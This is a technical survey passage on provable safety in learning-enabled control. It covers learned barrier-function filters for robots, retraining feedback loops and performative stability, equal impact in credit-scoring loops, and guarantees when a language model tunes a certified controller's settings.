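*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tests two learned barrier functions as safety filters on a delivery robot that drives at constant speed. With either filter, the robot completed all ten random obstacle layouts. The best planner without a filter completed seven, and purely geometric planners completed at most four. Ten layouts are too few for a statistical comparison, as the paper states, and the best unfiltered planner also used a different planning method.

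The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, perhaps because of sensor noise or model error. When it did, the robot was outside the predicted safe set, so no invariance guarantee applied. The robot still had no collisions, because the designers had enlarged the obstacles in its map by a safety margin.

### Proving a learned barrier function

A learned barrier function needs verification, just as a learned Lyapunov function does. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) take a trained network h and search for a set on which h is provably a barrier function. The plant model and the controller are ReLU networks, and h has a single hidden layer.

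Their program first uses the verifier CROWN to find a region where the barrier inequality holds. It then looks for a connected piece of the set h ≥ 0 that lies entirely inside this region. The neurons of h divide the state space into cells where h is linear, so the program can move between neighbouring cells by solving small linear programs. A loop that moves in steps could jump from the certified piece to a separate one where h is also positive but some states are forbidden. The program therefore checks that h is negative throughout the surrounding area that the next state could reach.

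This took about 9 seconds on a laptop for a pendulum with two state variables and 18 seconds for a bicycle with three. The networks for h had only 20 and 10 neurons, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The plant models were networks fitted to 2,000 samples of the real equations, so the proof would need an error bound to cover the real equations. The proof also applies to one fixed controller, not to a filter for arbitrary actions. But a Simplex design needs a backup controller with a proved invariant set, which this method can supply.

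Li and colleagues explain that, for deeper networks, the α,β-CROWN verifier can check barrier conditions over a region just as it checks Lyapunov conditions.

### Building the condition into the output layer

A filter can also be built into the network as its output layer. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a valid barrier function, which limits the permitted actions at each state to a polytope. If the network's action lies in the polytope, the output layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer computes several projections onto the polytope's boundaries and uses the closest permitted one. Because training includes this layer, the controller adapts to the constraint. A second network learns how quickly the state may approach the boundary of the safe set, replacing the fixed α. Zhao and colleagues prove that the safe set is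 invariant if every state has at least one permitted action.

In a simulation with three obstacles, their controller had an average cost of 226, compared with 379 for an ordinary filter with a well-chosen fixed setting and 1,095 for one with a poor setting. None of the three broke a constraint. A network that was only penalised for violations during training broke constraints in 2.7 per cent of test cases. However, the simulated robot could change its velocity instantly, so stopping was always a safe action.

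### When no safe action exists

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many published guarantees assume without proof that their barrier function is valid. For example, most machines can't stop instantly, so the distance to an obstacle is only a candidate barrier function until someone shows that, at every state in the safe set, some action within the actuator's limits satisfies the barrier condition.

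With h = d, the speeding car from the first section counts as safe until it hits the wall. The safe set must account for speed v and maximum braking a by requiring d ≥ v²/(2a) whenever the car is approaching the wall. At 5 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs at least 2.5 metres to stop.

Kim simulated both kinds of robot among ten fixed obstacles, with 100 runs per setting. The robot that could change its velocity instantly never collided, even under a crude rule that only required its next position to be free. The robot with limited acceleration collided in 87 to 93 per cent of runs under a similar rule. A barrier-function filter that accounted for speed did better, but its collision rate depended on a gain that corresponds to α. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision.

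| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

The collisions prove that the larger gains are invalid in these conditions. Kim points out that the smaller gains could still be invalid, even though no collisions were recorded with them.

Valid barrier functions do exist for many such machines, and an engineer can often obtain one by lowering the gain or top speed and verifying the result. Looking further ahead also helps. In *BarrierFormer* (2026), a learned controller's safety rate rose from 84 to 100 per cent when training applied the barrier condition to six predicted steps instead of only the next one. Filters with a backup plan avoid the problem by accepting an action only when they have already found a safe manoeuvre to follow it. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that simulates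 several fallback policies in parallel and chooses among them. In flight tests, a quadrotor used it to avoid up to 12 virtual moving obstacles. But the filter simulates only 1.5 seconds ahead, so it can't guarantee safety beyond that without a proved terminal set.

Moving obstacles are difficult because they can hit a robot that stands still. In Kim's simulated crowds of 20 moving obstacles, a filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 19.4 to 10.8 per cent. The remaining collisions fit Kim's warning that constraints from several obstacles can conflict, leaving no action that satisfies them all.

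### Wrong measurements and wrong models

A filter uses the measured state. If the robot's sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 1 metre, the filter permits steps of 0.2(d + 1), and a robot that always moves at this limit hits the wall on the eleventh step. Subtracting 1 metre from every measurement prevents the collision, as long as the error never exceeds 1 metre. An error in the plant model needs a similar margin, but too large a margin can prevent the robot from making progress.

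Filters that estimate the model error during operation can use smaller margins. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares 250,000 possible wind forces with a small drone's most recent motion. In flight tests with a fan blowing, the barrier value never became negative. The filter also kept the drone safe while it carried a swinging load. But the candidate forces only go up to 0.2 newtons along each axis, so they don't cover stronger gusts.

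*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) assumes that the total effort of all disturbances stays below a budget D. Many robust filters instead assume a maximum strength at each instant, so they have to allow for a disturbance that stays at full strength forever. The paper defines J(x) as the least total effort that could cause a failure from state x while a fixed fallback controller is in charge. Its simplest filter uses the main controller while J is above D and the fallback otherwise. From a state with J = D, causing a failure under the fallback would take a total effort of at least D, and the disturbances are assumed to stay below that.

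This proof requires the exact J, but So and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning and do not verify the approximation. They tested the filter on a four-legged robot and on drones.

A filter may still prevent many accidents without exact models. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) adds a filter to a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 66 to 27 per cent, with no significant change in how often the robot completed its task.

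### Safe but stuck

Suppose the goal is directly behind a pillar and the controller always tells the robot to move straight ahead. The filter shortens each step as the robot approaches, so the robot creeps towards the pillar and never gets around it. Zhao and colleagues found that networks with a filter added after training got stuck more often than their own version, which has the filter built in.

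Filtering can also lower the success rate when the controller has not been trained to work with the filter. In *SAGE* (2026), a study of human–robot collaboration, a filter reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand time steps, but task success fell from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. With a training method adapted to the filter, success rose to 71.0 per cent and collisions fell to 0.5. *FAITH* (2026) likewise reports worse task performance when a policy has not trained through its filter.

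Training a policy to avoid unsafe actions does not always make it safe to remove the filter afterwards. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tests filter-free policies on real drones. In one tight layout, the policy steered two drones towards each other and they touched. In Kim's crowds, training with a barrier-based reward led to collisions in 15.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 10.8 per cent for the ordinary policy with a filter.

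A safety filter does not make a loop stable either. For example, a filter with h = 10 − |x| and α = 0.2 can keep the state of the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) within ±10 under the poor controller u(k) = −0.1x(k). The state grows by 10% at each step until |x| exceeds about 6.7. The filter then limits |x(k+1)| to at most 2 + 0.8|x(k)|, so |x| approaches 10 and never returns to zero. A Simplex design can use a backup controller that also stabilises the plant, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes. In a barrier-function filter, the engineer can add a Lyapunov condition to the optimisation, but must then prove that, at every state, some action satisfies both conditions.

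## What can be guaranteed when an AI system changes the people whose data it uses?

The plants in the previous sections were mostly machines, and their equations stayed the same whichever controller was used. In credit scoring or video recommendation, the plant is a population. A company trains a model on data about people, the people react to its predictions, and the company trains the next version on the resulting data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, when a traffic app recommends an empty road, drivers follow the recommendation and the road soon fills up.

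One would like to prove that the model in such a loop settles instead of changing with every retraining, and that each person's long-run outcome does not depend on early luck. A loop can have one of these properties without the other.

### Retraining as a loop

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce while a model with parameters θ is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the model that has the lowest average loss on data from D(θ):

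θ(t+1) = G(θ(t)).

Repeatedly retraining a model on the data its deployment produces forms a closed loop in which the model is the state and each retraining is one step. A model is an equilibrium of this loop, or "performatively stable", if retraining on the data from its own deployment returns the same model.

Suppose θ is a bank's predicted default rate in per cent, the actual rates z have mean 1 + εθ, and the loss is (z − θ)². The mean minimises the expected loss, so retraining gives θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t). With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the prediction moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and converges to 2. With ε = 1.2, it moves to 1, 2.2 and 3.64 and passes 100 per cent after 17 rounds, by which point the formula no longer describes real borrowers. There is also an equilibrium at −5 when ε = 1.2, but retraining moves the prediction away from it.

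The traffic app has a negative ε because a prediction of free roads attracts drivers. With ε = −0.5, retraining overshoots and undershoots by less each time and settles at about 0.67, but with ε = −1.2 the swings grow.

### When retraining contracts

The general condition involves three numbers: the sensitivity ε, the smoothness β and the strong convexity γ. The distance between the data distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. Perdomo and colleagues measure this distance by how far, on average, the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Changing a data point changes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ by at most β times the size of the change. The loss has curvature at least γ, so the gradient's size is at least γ times the distance from the minimum.

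Compare two deployed models θ and θ′, and let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the results of retraining. On data from D(θ′), the average gradient at b is zero, because b is the best fit there. Replacing this data with data from D(θ) changes the gradient by at most β · ε‖θ − θ′‖. But on data from D(θ) the best fit is a, so strong convexity makes the gradient at b at least γ‖a − b‖. Together these give

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

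If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting model. This short proof assumes the best fits lie inside the permitted range of parameters, but the full proof also covers fits on its boundary. For the squared loss in the bank example, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε.

In practice, ε depends on how hard it is for people to change their features. In one model that Perdomo and colleagues use, loan applicants change features such as the number of open credit lines to get a better score. An applicant with features x changes them to x − εθ, where θ contains the score's weights. Retraining therefore converges more easily if the score relies on features that are hard to manipulate.

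All three conditions are needed. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even for a tiny ε. For example, let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the data be z = εθ, and let the loss be zθ. If θ starts slightly positive, z is also positive, so retraining moves θ to −1, where the loss is lowest. This makes z negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1, and the model keeps alternating between the two extremes.

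Real retraining uses a finite sample, which adds an error to each round. By the input-to-state stability (ISS) bound from the first section, errors of at most 0.01 per round can move the bank's model by up to 0.01/(1 − ε) in the long run. That is 0.02 for ε = 0.5 and 0.1 for ε = 0.9. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) estimates the strength of the feedback from data and adjusts confidence intervals for it. Unadjusted intervals can be too narrow when the feedback is strong, though it was fairly mild in the paper's two practical settings.

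### A stable model need not be a good one

With ε = 0.5, the bank's model predicts a default rate of 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of the borrowers default. If the bank had predicted no defaults, the rate would have been 1 per cent. The predictions therefore cause half of the defaults, and the squared loss does not measure this harm.

Adding the cost of each default to the loss would not change the result. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so this cost is the same for every candidate model and has no effect on which one fits best.

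A stable model may not have the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues compare it with the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest average loss on the data that results from its own use. In their example, each person has a feature X of +1 or −1. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θX for some outcome, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

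If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75 per cent for people with X = 1, and the outcome occurs for 75 per cent of them. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, but the outcome then occurs for 77 per cent. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because using it moves the probability of the outcome further from 50 per cent, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This change may help or harm people, depending on what is being predicted.

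The two models are close when the influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that their distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data. When the influence is strong, this bound may be too large to be useful.

### Strong influence and stable signals

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) treats strong influence as the normal case. It assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model and calls this part the stable signal. On a video platform, for example, the time people spend watching video x might average s(x) + εf(x), where s(x) is the stable signal, such as the video's quality, and f(x) is the predicted watch time. The prediction affects actual watch time because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently.

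The platform can add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. Retraining then gives

f(t+1) = (s + εf(t)) / (1 + δ),

which converges to s/(1 + δ − ε) if |ε| is below 1 + δ. Machine-learning engineers normally use such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it reduces the gain of the loop. In the bank example with ε = 1.2, a penalty of δ = 0.5 lowers the factor to 0.8, and the model converges to about 3.3.

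This limit is not an accurate prediction, because a forecast of 3.3 leads to an actual rate of 5. But it is proportional to the stable signal, so ranking videos by prediction also ranks them by quality. Without a penalty in the loss, the stable model would be s/(1 − 1.2) = −5s, which ranks the worst video first, so performative stability would be a poor goal here.

Convergence can be slow. If watch time is 90 per cent influence and 10 per cent quality, each round without a penalty multiplies the error by 0.9, so the error halves about every seven rounds. The platform can save time by calculating ε from three successive models and using it to solve for the stable model. In the bank example, the three models are 0, 1 and 1.5. The second change is half the first, so ε is 0.5 and the stable model is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

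If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then approach the direction of the stable signal for any positive ε, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction.

The ranking can go wrong when the influence differs between items. Hardt's formula then becomes s(x)/(1 + δ − ε(x)). For example, suppose there is no penalty and two videos have stable signals of 1 and 0.9. If the influence is 0.5 for the better video and 0.6 for the other, the predictions settle at 2 and 2.25, so the worse video stays ranked first. The stable signal can also include things other than quality, such as a lasting prejudice among viewers.

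### Training on model-generated text

A language model that trains on text from its own earlier versions is in the same kind of loop. Let P(t) be the model's distribution for the next word in a given context, P* the distribution in real text, and λ the share of generated text in the training data. With unlimited data and perfect training, Hardt obtains

P(t+1) − P* = λ(P(t) − P*).

With 90 per cent generated text, about 12 per cent of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. The error still goes to zero if the share of real text shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares of all rounds add up to infinity. This condition holds for a share proportional to 1/t but not for one proportional to 1/t².

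Developers often keep old data instead of replacing it. If each round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool, the error after t rounds falls only in proportion to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

Hardt's formula assumes unlimited data, so a model that trains only on its own output stays exactly as it is. With finite data, such a loop can fail by losing rare words. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand is missing from 37 per cent of thousand-word samples, and a model that learns only from one of those samples cannot recover it. Hardt cites earlier work in which repeated training on generated text lost parts of the distribution in this way, and other work in which real data prevented the loss. The formula also assumes that the model has not influenced the real text, which is harder to ensure once people write with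 its help.

### Stability without contraction

Some loops have no stable model. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

In an extreme version, every student graduates if the prediction θ is below 0.5, and none graduate otherwise. If the model predicts 0, all students get help and graduate, so the retrained model predicts 1. Then nobody gets help and nobody graduates, so the next model predicts 0 again. No prediction is stable, because each one produces data that contradicts it.

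Training on all past data instead of only the latest gives the predictions 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, which approach 0.5. The outcomes still switch between 0 and 1, but about half of them are 1. No fixed prediction would have fitted the collected data much better than the predictions the school used.

Farina and Perdomo define performative stability for a mixture, which is a set of models from which the system draws one at random for each prediction. A mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

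Farina and Perdomo's theorem uses regret from online learning, where an algorithm updates its model after every data point. Regret is the total loss of the T models the algorithm used, minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. With a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than T, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the model. People's reactions can be no worse than such an opponent's choices, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how people react. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of the T models is, in expectation, stable to within Regret/T. For gradient descent on a convex loss, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

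However, the mixture keeps drawing models at random, so two identical students can get different predictions on the same day. The theorem also requires a convex loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a counterexample with a non-convex loss in which every mixture is at least 0.25 away from stability. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover ordinary deep learning.

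The table compares what the theorems say about the two kinds of stability.

| Loss and reactions | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, strongly convex loss, εβ/γ below 1 | Unique, and retraining finds it | Efficient to find |
| Smooth, strongly convex loss, εβ/γ well above 1 | Exists, but hard to find | Efficient to find |
| Convex loss, any reactions | May not exist | Efficient to find |
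| Non-convex loss, any reactions | May not exist | May not exist |

In the second row, "hard" means PPAD-hard. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems, which also include finding Nash equilibria in games.

### How many deployments it takes

Every step in these procedures is an experiment on real people. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments may therefore matter more than the amount of data.

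One proposed method needs about d · log(1/τ) deployments for a model with d parameters, where τ is the permitted distance from stability. After each deployment, the company measures the average gradient of the loss on the new data. The gradient shows which side of the deployed model to search next, so the method can discard roughly half of the remaining candidates. At the end, an offline calculation assigns weights to the deployed models and returns them as a mixture. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of these models gives a single stable model.

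Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 46 deployments for 10 parameters and τ = 0.01, while the 1/√T bound for gradient descent gives 10,000. At 36 releases a year, the first would take about 1.3 years and the second about 278 years.

The method saves the most deployments for models with few parameters, such as simple scorecards. With a million parameters and the same τ, it would need over four million deployments, while the bound for gradient descent does not grow with d in the same way. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for τ below 1/d, no algorithm can do much better than d · log(1/τ) in the worst case.

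The basic theory also assumes that people react only to the current model, but habits and credit histories last longer than one release. A version of Farina and Perdomo's mixture theorem allows the data to depend on all earlier models, though its guarantee still covers the average loss rather than any one person.

### Equal treatment and equal impact

A lender's overall default rate can stay at 2 per cent while the lender refuses the same people every year. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) takes two requirements from US civil-rights law and defines them for feedback loops.

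Equal treatment concerns a single pass through the loop. All users receive the same information from the system, and their outcomes are equal and do not depend on the starting state. Equal impact concerns repeated passes. Let yᵢ(k) be user i's outcome at step k, for example 1 if the user repays a loan and 0 otherwise. The average

(yᵢ(0) + yᵢ(1) + … + yᵢ(k)) / (k + 1)

must tend to a limit as k grows, the limit must not depend on the starting state, and it must be the same for every user. Either requirement can also apply only within groups of users who share an attribute that the law does not protect, such as income.

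The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. The rule treats everybody alike, but people on low incomes default on such a loan more often and then lose access to credit. A limit of three times annual salary treats people differently according to income, but may let those on low incomes repay and build up a credit history.

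Equal impact requires ergodicity, which means that the system converges to the same long-run distribution from any starting state. Suppose a lender accepts only people who have borrowed before, and two people apply who are identical except that one happened to get a loan before the rule was introduced. She borrows every year, while the other never can. Their long-run averages differ only because they started in different states.

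In an ergodic loop, two identical users have the same long-run average. Because the users are identical, swapping their starting positions would swap their averages. But the averages don't depend on the starting positions, so they must be equal. For users who differ, ergodicity ensures only that each has a well-defined average, and a separate check is needed to show whether the averages are equal.

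The definition depends only on long-run averages, so a rule can satisfy it even if outcomes differ greatly between groups for decades. If members of one group have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting each year under the $50,000 rule and members of another have a 1 per cent chance, they keep access to credit for about 10 and 100 years on average, respectively. Everyone eventually defaults and loses access, so all the long-run averages are zero and the rule formally satisfies equal impact. Zhou and colleagues use the rule as an example of unequal impact, and its impact is unequal over any human lifetime.

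### Contraction on average

To prove ergodicity, one can model the loop as a set of maps F₁, F₂ and so on. At each step, chance selects one map, with probability pₘ for the map Fₘ, and applies it to the state. The loop contracts on average if there is a number C below 1 such that, for every pair of different states x and x̂,

Σₘ pₘ ‖Fₘ(x) − Fₘ(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖ < C.

Suppose one map halves all distances and is selected with probability 0.6, while the other stretches them by a factor of 1.3 and is selected with probability 0.4. The average factor is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 1.3 = 0.82, so the loop is ergodic. If two copies of the loop start in different states and receive the same random draws, their expected distance shrinks by 18 per cent per step, to under 2 per cent of its initial value after 20 steps, so the effect of the starting state disappears. The distance can still grow for a while, since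 four stretches in a row, which have a probability of about 2.6 per cent, nearly triple it.

The test can fail even when the loop is ergodic. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between two copies of the loop by either 0.5 or 1.8, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.15, which is above 1, so the test fails. But one step of each kind together multiplies the distance by 0.9, so the copies still approach each other in the long run.

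In a loop with people, the probabilities usually depend on what the AI system tells those people. Two copies may then receive different signals and draw different maps, so the proof needs further conditions. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the probabilities should change gradually with the state and stay away from 0 and 1.

Decisions such as "approved" and "denied" give each user only a few possible states. Zhou and colleagues represent these states as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another if the loop can make that move in one step. The loop is ergodic if, for some number n, it can get from every state to every other in exactly n steps.

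### A credit-scoring simulation

Zhou and colleagues illustrate equal impact with simulated mortgages for 1,000 households between 2002 and 2020. A logistic regression retrains every year on two inputs, the household's past default rate and whether its income exceeds $15,000. The model's score determines which households get a mortgage of 3.5 times their income. In five runs, the average default rates of Black, white and Asian households fell to similar levels, and so did the rates of individual households.

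This is an observation over 19 yearly steps and not a proof of convergence. The simulation draws each household's income every year from US census figures for its race, so a poor household is unlikely to stay poor. This makes the effect of the starting state fade more easily than it would in reality.

Access to credit can also be unequal when default rates are equal. In Zhou and colleagues' example scorecard, a household earning $15,000 or less scores at most 0, even if it has never defaulted. The cutoff for a mortgage in the simulation is 0.4, so no such household would get a mortgage under that scorecard.

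### How integral action makes luck permanent

Many controllers use integral action, which means they add up all their past errors and keep adjusting their signal until the error disappears. Integral action is part of the common proportional-integral (PI) controller. It is popular because it removes lasting errors in the total, but it can also destroy ergodicity.

Suppose two identical commuters use a car park that should hold one car on average. The operator changes a daily surcharge π according to the number of cars y:

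π(k+1) = π(k) + 0.05(y(k) − 1).

Suppose also that both commuters keep to their habits while the surcharge is between 1 and 2, and otherwise toss a coin each morning to decide whether to park. If the surcharge starts at 1.5 and only the first commuter has the habit of parking, then y is 1 and the surcharge never changes, so the first commuter parks every day and the second never does. If only the second starts with the habit, the roles are permanently swapped, and the controller still meets its target exactly.

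A controller with fading memory avoids this. With π(k+1) = 0.9π(k) + 0.05(y(k) − 1), the surcharge drops below 1 after four days and stays there. Both commuters then toss coins, and each parks on half of all days. But errors in the total may persist. If the commuters parked with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, an average of 1.4 cars would park each day, and the surcharge would settle around 0.2 without correcting the excess.

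*On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (2018) shows that integral action can destroy ergodicity even when every user behaves harmlessly, and that stable controllers without integral action preserve ergodicity for certain populations and filters. *On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (2017) proves that a loop with integral action cannot be ergodic when users have finitely many states and both their consumption and the filter's coefficients are rational numbers. The accumulated error can then change only in multiples of some fixed step, so two controllers whose starting values differ by a fraction of that step can never reach the same state.

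Such a small difference might hardly matter to users, but the effect can also be large. In one example in the same paper, a controller keeps two of four users active, and the result depends heavily on the controller's initial state.

The remedy also applies to larger systems. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters* (2021) considers a fleet of hybrid cars that switch randomly between electric and combustion power in response to a pollution signal. The fleet does not have a unique long-run distribution under a PI controller, but an approximation of that controller with fading memory satisfies the conditions for a unique distribution.

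Recommenders that accumulate clicks can similarly make an early lead permanent. Suppose a recommender shows one of two equally good songs at a time, with probabilities equal to their shares of past clicks. Each song starts with one click and gains another whenever it is shown. The shares converge, but the first song's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the recommender instead chooses by coin toss a tenth of the time, both shares tend to one half. The coin tosses act as a stable signal, and convergence is about as slow as in the growing text pool with a tenth of real text.

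### Estimating contraction with the interconnect toolkit

Several AI systems may influence the same people. On a ride-hailing platform, for example, one system sets incentives for drivers and another for passengers. Nazarov and colleagues provide an open-source toolkit, humancompatible.interconnect, for modelling such combinations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. An engineer describes each controller, population, delay and filter as a node in a graph and connects the nodes. The ride-hailing platform is a cascade, in which the first system's part of the loop feeds into the second's.

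The toolkit combines the states of all nodes into a single state x. Each combination of user choices corresponds to one map Fₘ, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. The number of maps grows quickly with the number of users. One of the paper's examples has two populations of 20 users each. If every user chooses between two responses, there are 2⁴⁰ maps, or about a trillion.

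Checking every case is impractical, so the toolkit estimates the contraction factor C by simulation. The engineer supplies a list of reference signals and probabilities, and a function runs the model with them and returns the estimate. The toolkit can also plot the distribution of a signal after many steps for different inputs, which may reveal an obvious dependence on the input.

Nazarov and colleagues say the toolkit provides guarantees in advance, but an estimate from simulations is weaker than a guarantee because it may miss the worst pair of states. In the car park with integral action, for example, simulations that start without a surcharge would never show the permanent inequality. The surcharge can enter the range from 1 to 2 only when both commuters park or neither does, so the case with one habitual parker never arises.

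The toolkit's use of PyTorch makes a stronger approach possible in principle, which is to prove that every component is a contraction. The whole loop is then a contraction too, and the long-run averages exist. The proof requires upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of any neural networks in the loop. Nazarov and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation. They report that methods with a bounded error handle networks with depths and widths in the hundreds on standard test cases, while methods that scale to any network give no error bound in advance.

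Even a proved factor would apply only to the user response curves the engineer specified. Zhou and colleagues point out that these curves usually come from data about an existing process, and that giving people new information creates a feedback loop that did not exist when the data was collected. A model of borrowers that fits ten years of records may therefore become inaccurate once borrowers can see their scores.

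## Can a language model supervise a physical control loop without voiding its guarantee?

A greenhouse controller that adjusts the heating every few seconds can have a Lyapunov proof, but it can't read a frost warning or a note from the grower. A language model can, but it takes seconds to answer, may answer the same question differently the next time, and is sometimes confidently wrong. Engineers can therefore let the certified controller run the actuators and restrict the language model to changing the controller's settings. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends this arrangement after surveying work on communication networks, robots, vehicles, power grids and groups of cooperating machines.

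### A slow supervisor above a fast controller

The fast controller computes its action as u = κ(x; θ), where θ is a list of settings. These may be target values, limits, controller gains, an operating mode or, in a fleet of robots, the strength of the links between them. The language model proposes a new θ every few seconds or minutes, and the controller uses it until the next one arrives.

Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model gains more direct control of the actuators. In LLM4PLC, a language model writes code for industrial controllers, and conventional tools verify the code before it runs, so the full proof still holds. In LanguageMPC, a language model supervises a car by adjusting the parameters of its predictive controller. In RT-2, a model built on a vision-language model commands the robot directly, with essentially no formal guarantee.

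Whether a control loop's guarantee still holds under a language model's supervision depends on which settings the model may change. In the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5r(k), if the model sets only the target r and keeps it within ±1, a state x that starts in that range stays there, however erratically the target changes.

Letting a language model change the links between robots is riskier. Suppose four drones agree on a heading by steering towards their neighbours' headings. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links, determines how fast they agree. This eigenvalue is 2 for a ring with links of strength 1. If the model removes one link, it drops to 0.59, and agreement takes more than three times as long. Removing a second link splits the group, and the two parts may never agree. Du and Chan report that published work almost never certifies this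 kind of collective behaviour.

### Faults of a language model as faults of a network

When a controller receives measurements over a radio link, some arrive late and others never arrive. Control theorists have studied such networked control systems for decades. Du and Chan match the faults of a language model to those of a network so that they can use existing methods.

| Language model | Networked control | Method of analysis |
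|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | Lyapunov functionals that include the recent past |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost packet | Random models of packet loss |
| Numbers written as tokens | Quantisation, or rounding | Bounds on the rounding error |
| Wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | Input-to-state stability (ISS) |
| Calls at irregular times | Event-triggered sampling | Rules for when the next update is due |

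Delay can destabilise the slow loop even if the fast loop is stable. Suppose the fast loop brings a room to whatever target the model sets, and at each call the model corrects the target by 80 per cent of the measured error. If the readings are current, the error falls by 80 per cent per call. If they are one call old, the temperature oscillates but settles, and if they are two calls old, the oscillations grow. The slow loop therefore needs its own stability proof, but a language model has no fixed correction rule from which to derive one.

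After a failed call, the controller keeps the previous settings. If the model is called once a minute and each call has an independent 10% chance of failing, three calls in a row will fail about once a day, leaving the same settings in force for at least four minutes. Rounding is easier to handle, because a model that gives temperatures to the nearest half degree adds an error of at most 0.25 degrees.

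Wrong answers have no such natural limit. Du and Chan write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. They assume that

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε),

where β(ε) is a known bound on the probability of an error larger than ε. If κ has Lipschitz constant L with respect to its settings, an error δ changes the action by at most L‖δ‖. With L = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1, the action is off by at most 0.05, and the ISS bound from the first section then limits how far the state can move.

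### A template instead of a theorem

Du and Chan combine these steps into a general argument. If the fast loop with ideal settings is ISS and the model's error satisfies the probability bound, the whole system is stable up to a residual deviation that grows with the error bound and the time between calls. They call the argument "a design template, not a theorem", because each application needs its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing of calls.

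The probability bound is the weak point. Suppose the model makes one independent call a minute, and the error stays within ε with probability 0.999 at each call. The probability that it stays within ε for all 1,440 calls in a day is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 0.24, so the probability that it exceeds ε at least once that day is 0.76. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the failure rate per call would have to be about seven in a million. Showing that rate in tests with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 430,000 calls without a failure, or about 300 days at one call a minute.

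As with camera errors, failures are likely to come in runs, so they may affect fewer days but last longer. The controller also holds each wrong setting until the next call, so a fast loop has time to settle in the wrong state. The probability bound may not limit the size of errors above ε.

Du and Chan acknowledge that a language model's error is neither small nor well characterised. A model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones, so its error rate can't be inferred from its output probabilities. Du and Chan conclude that conformal prediction and other existing techniques do not yet provide the uniform bound that the template needs, and that neural network verifiers do not scale to language models.

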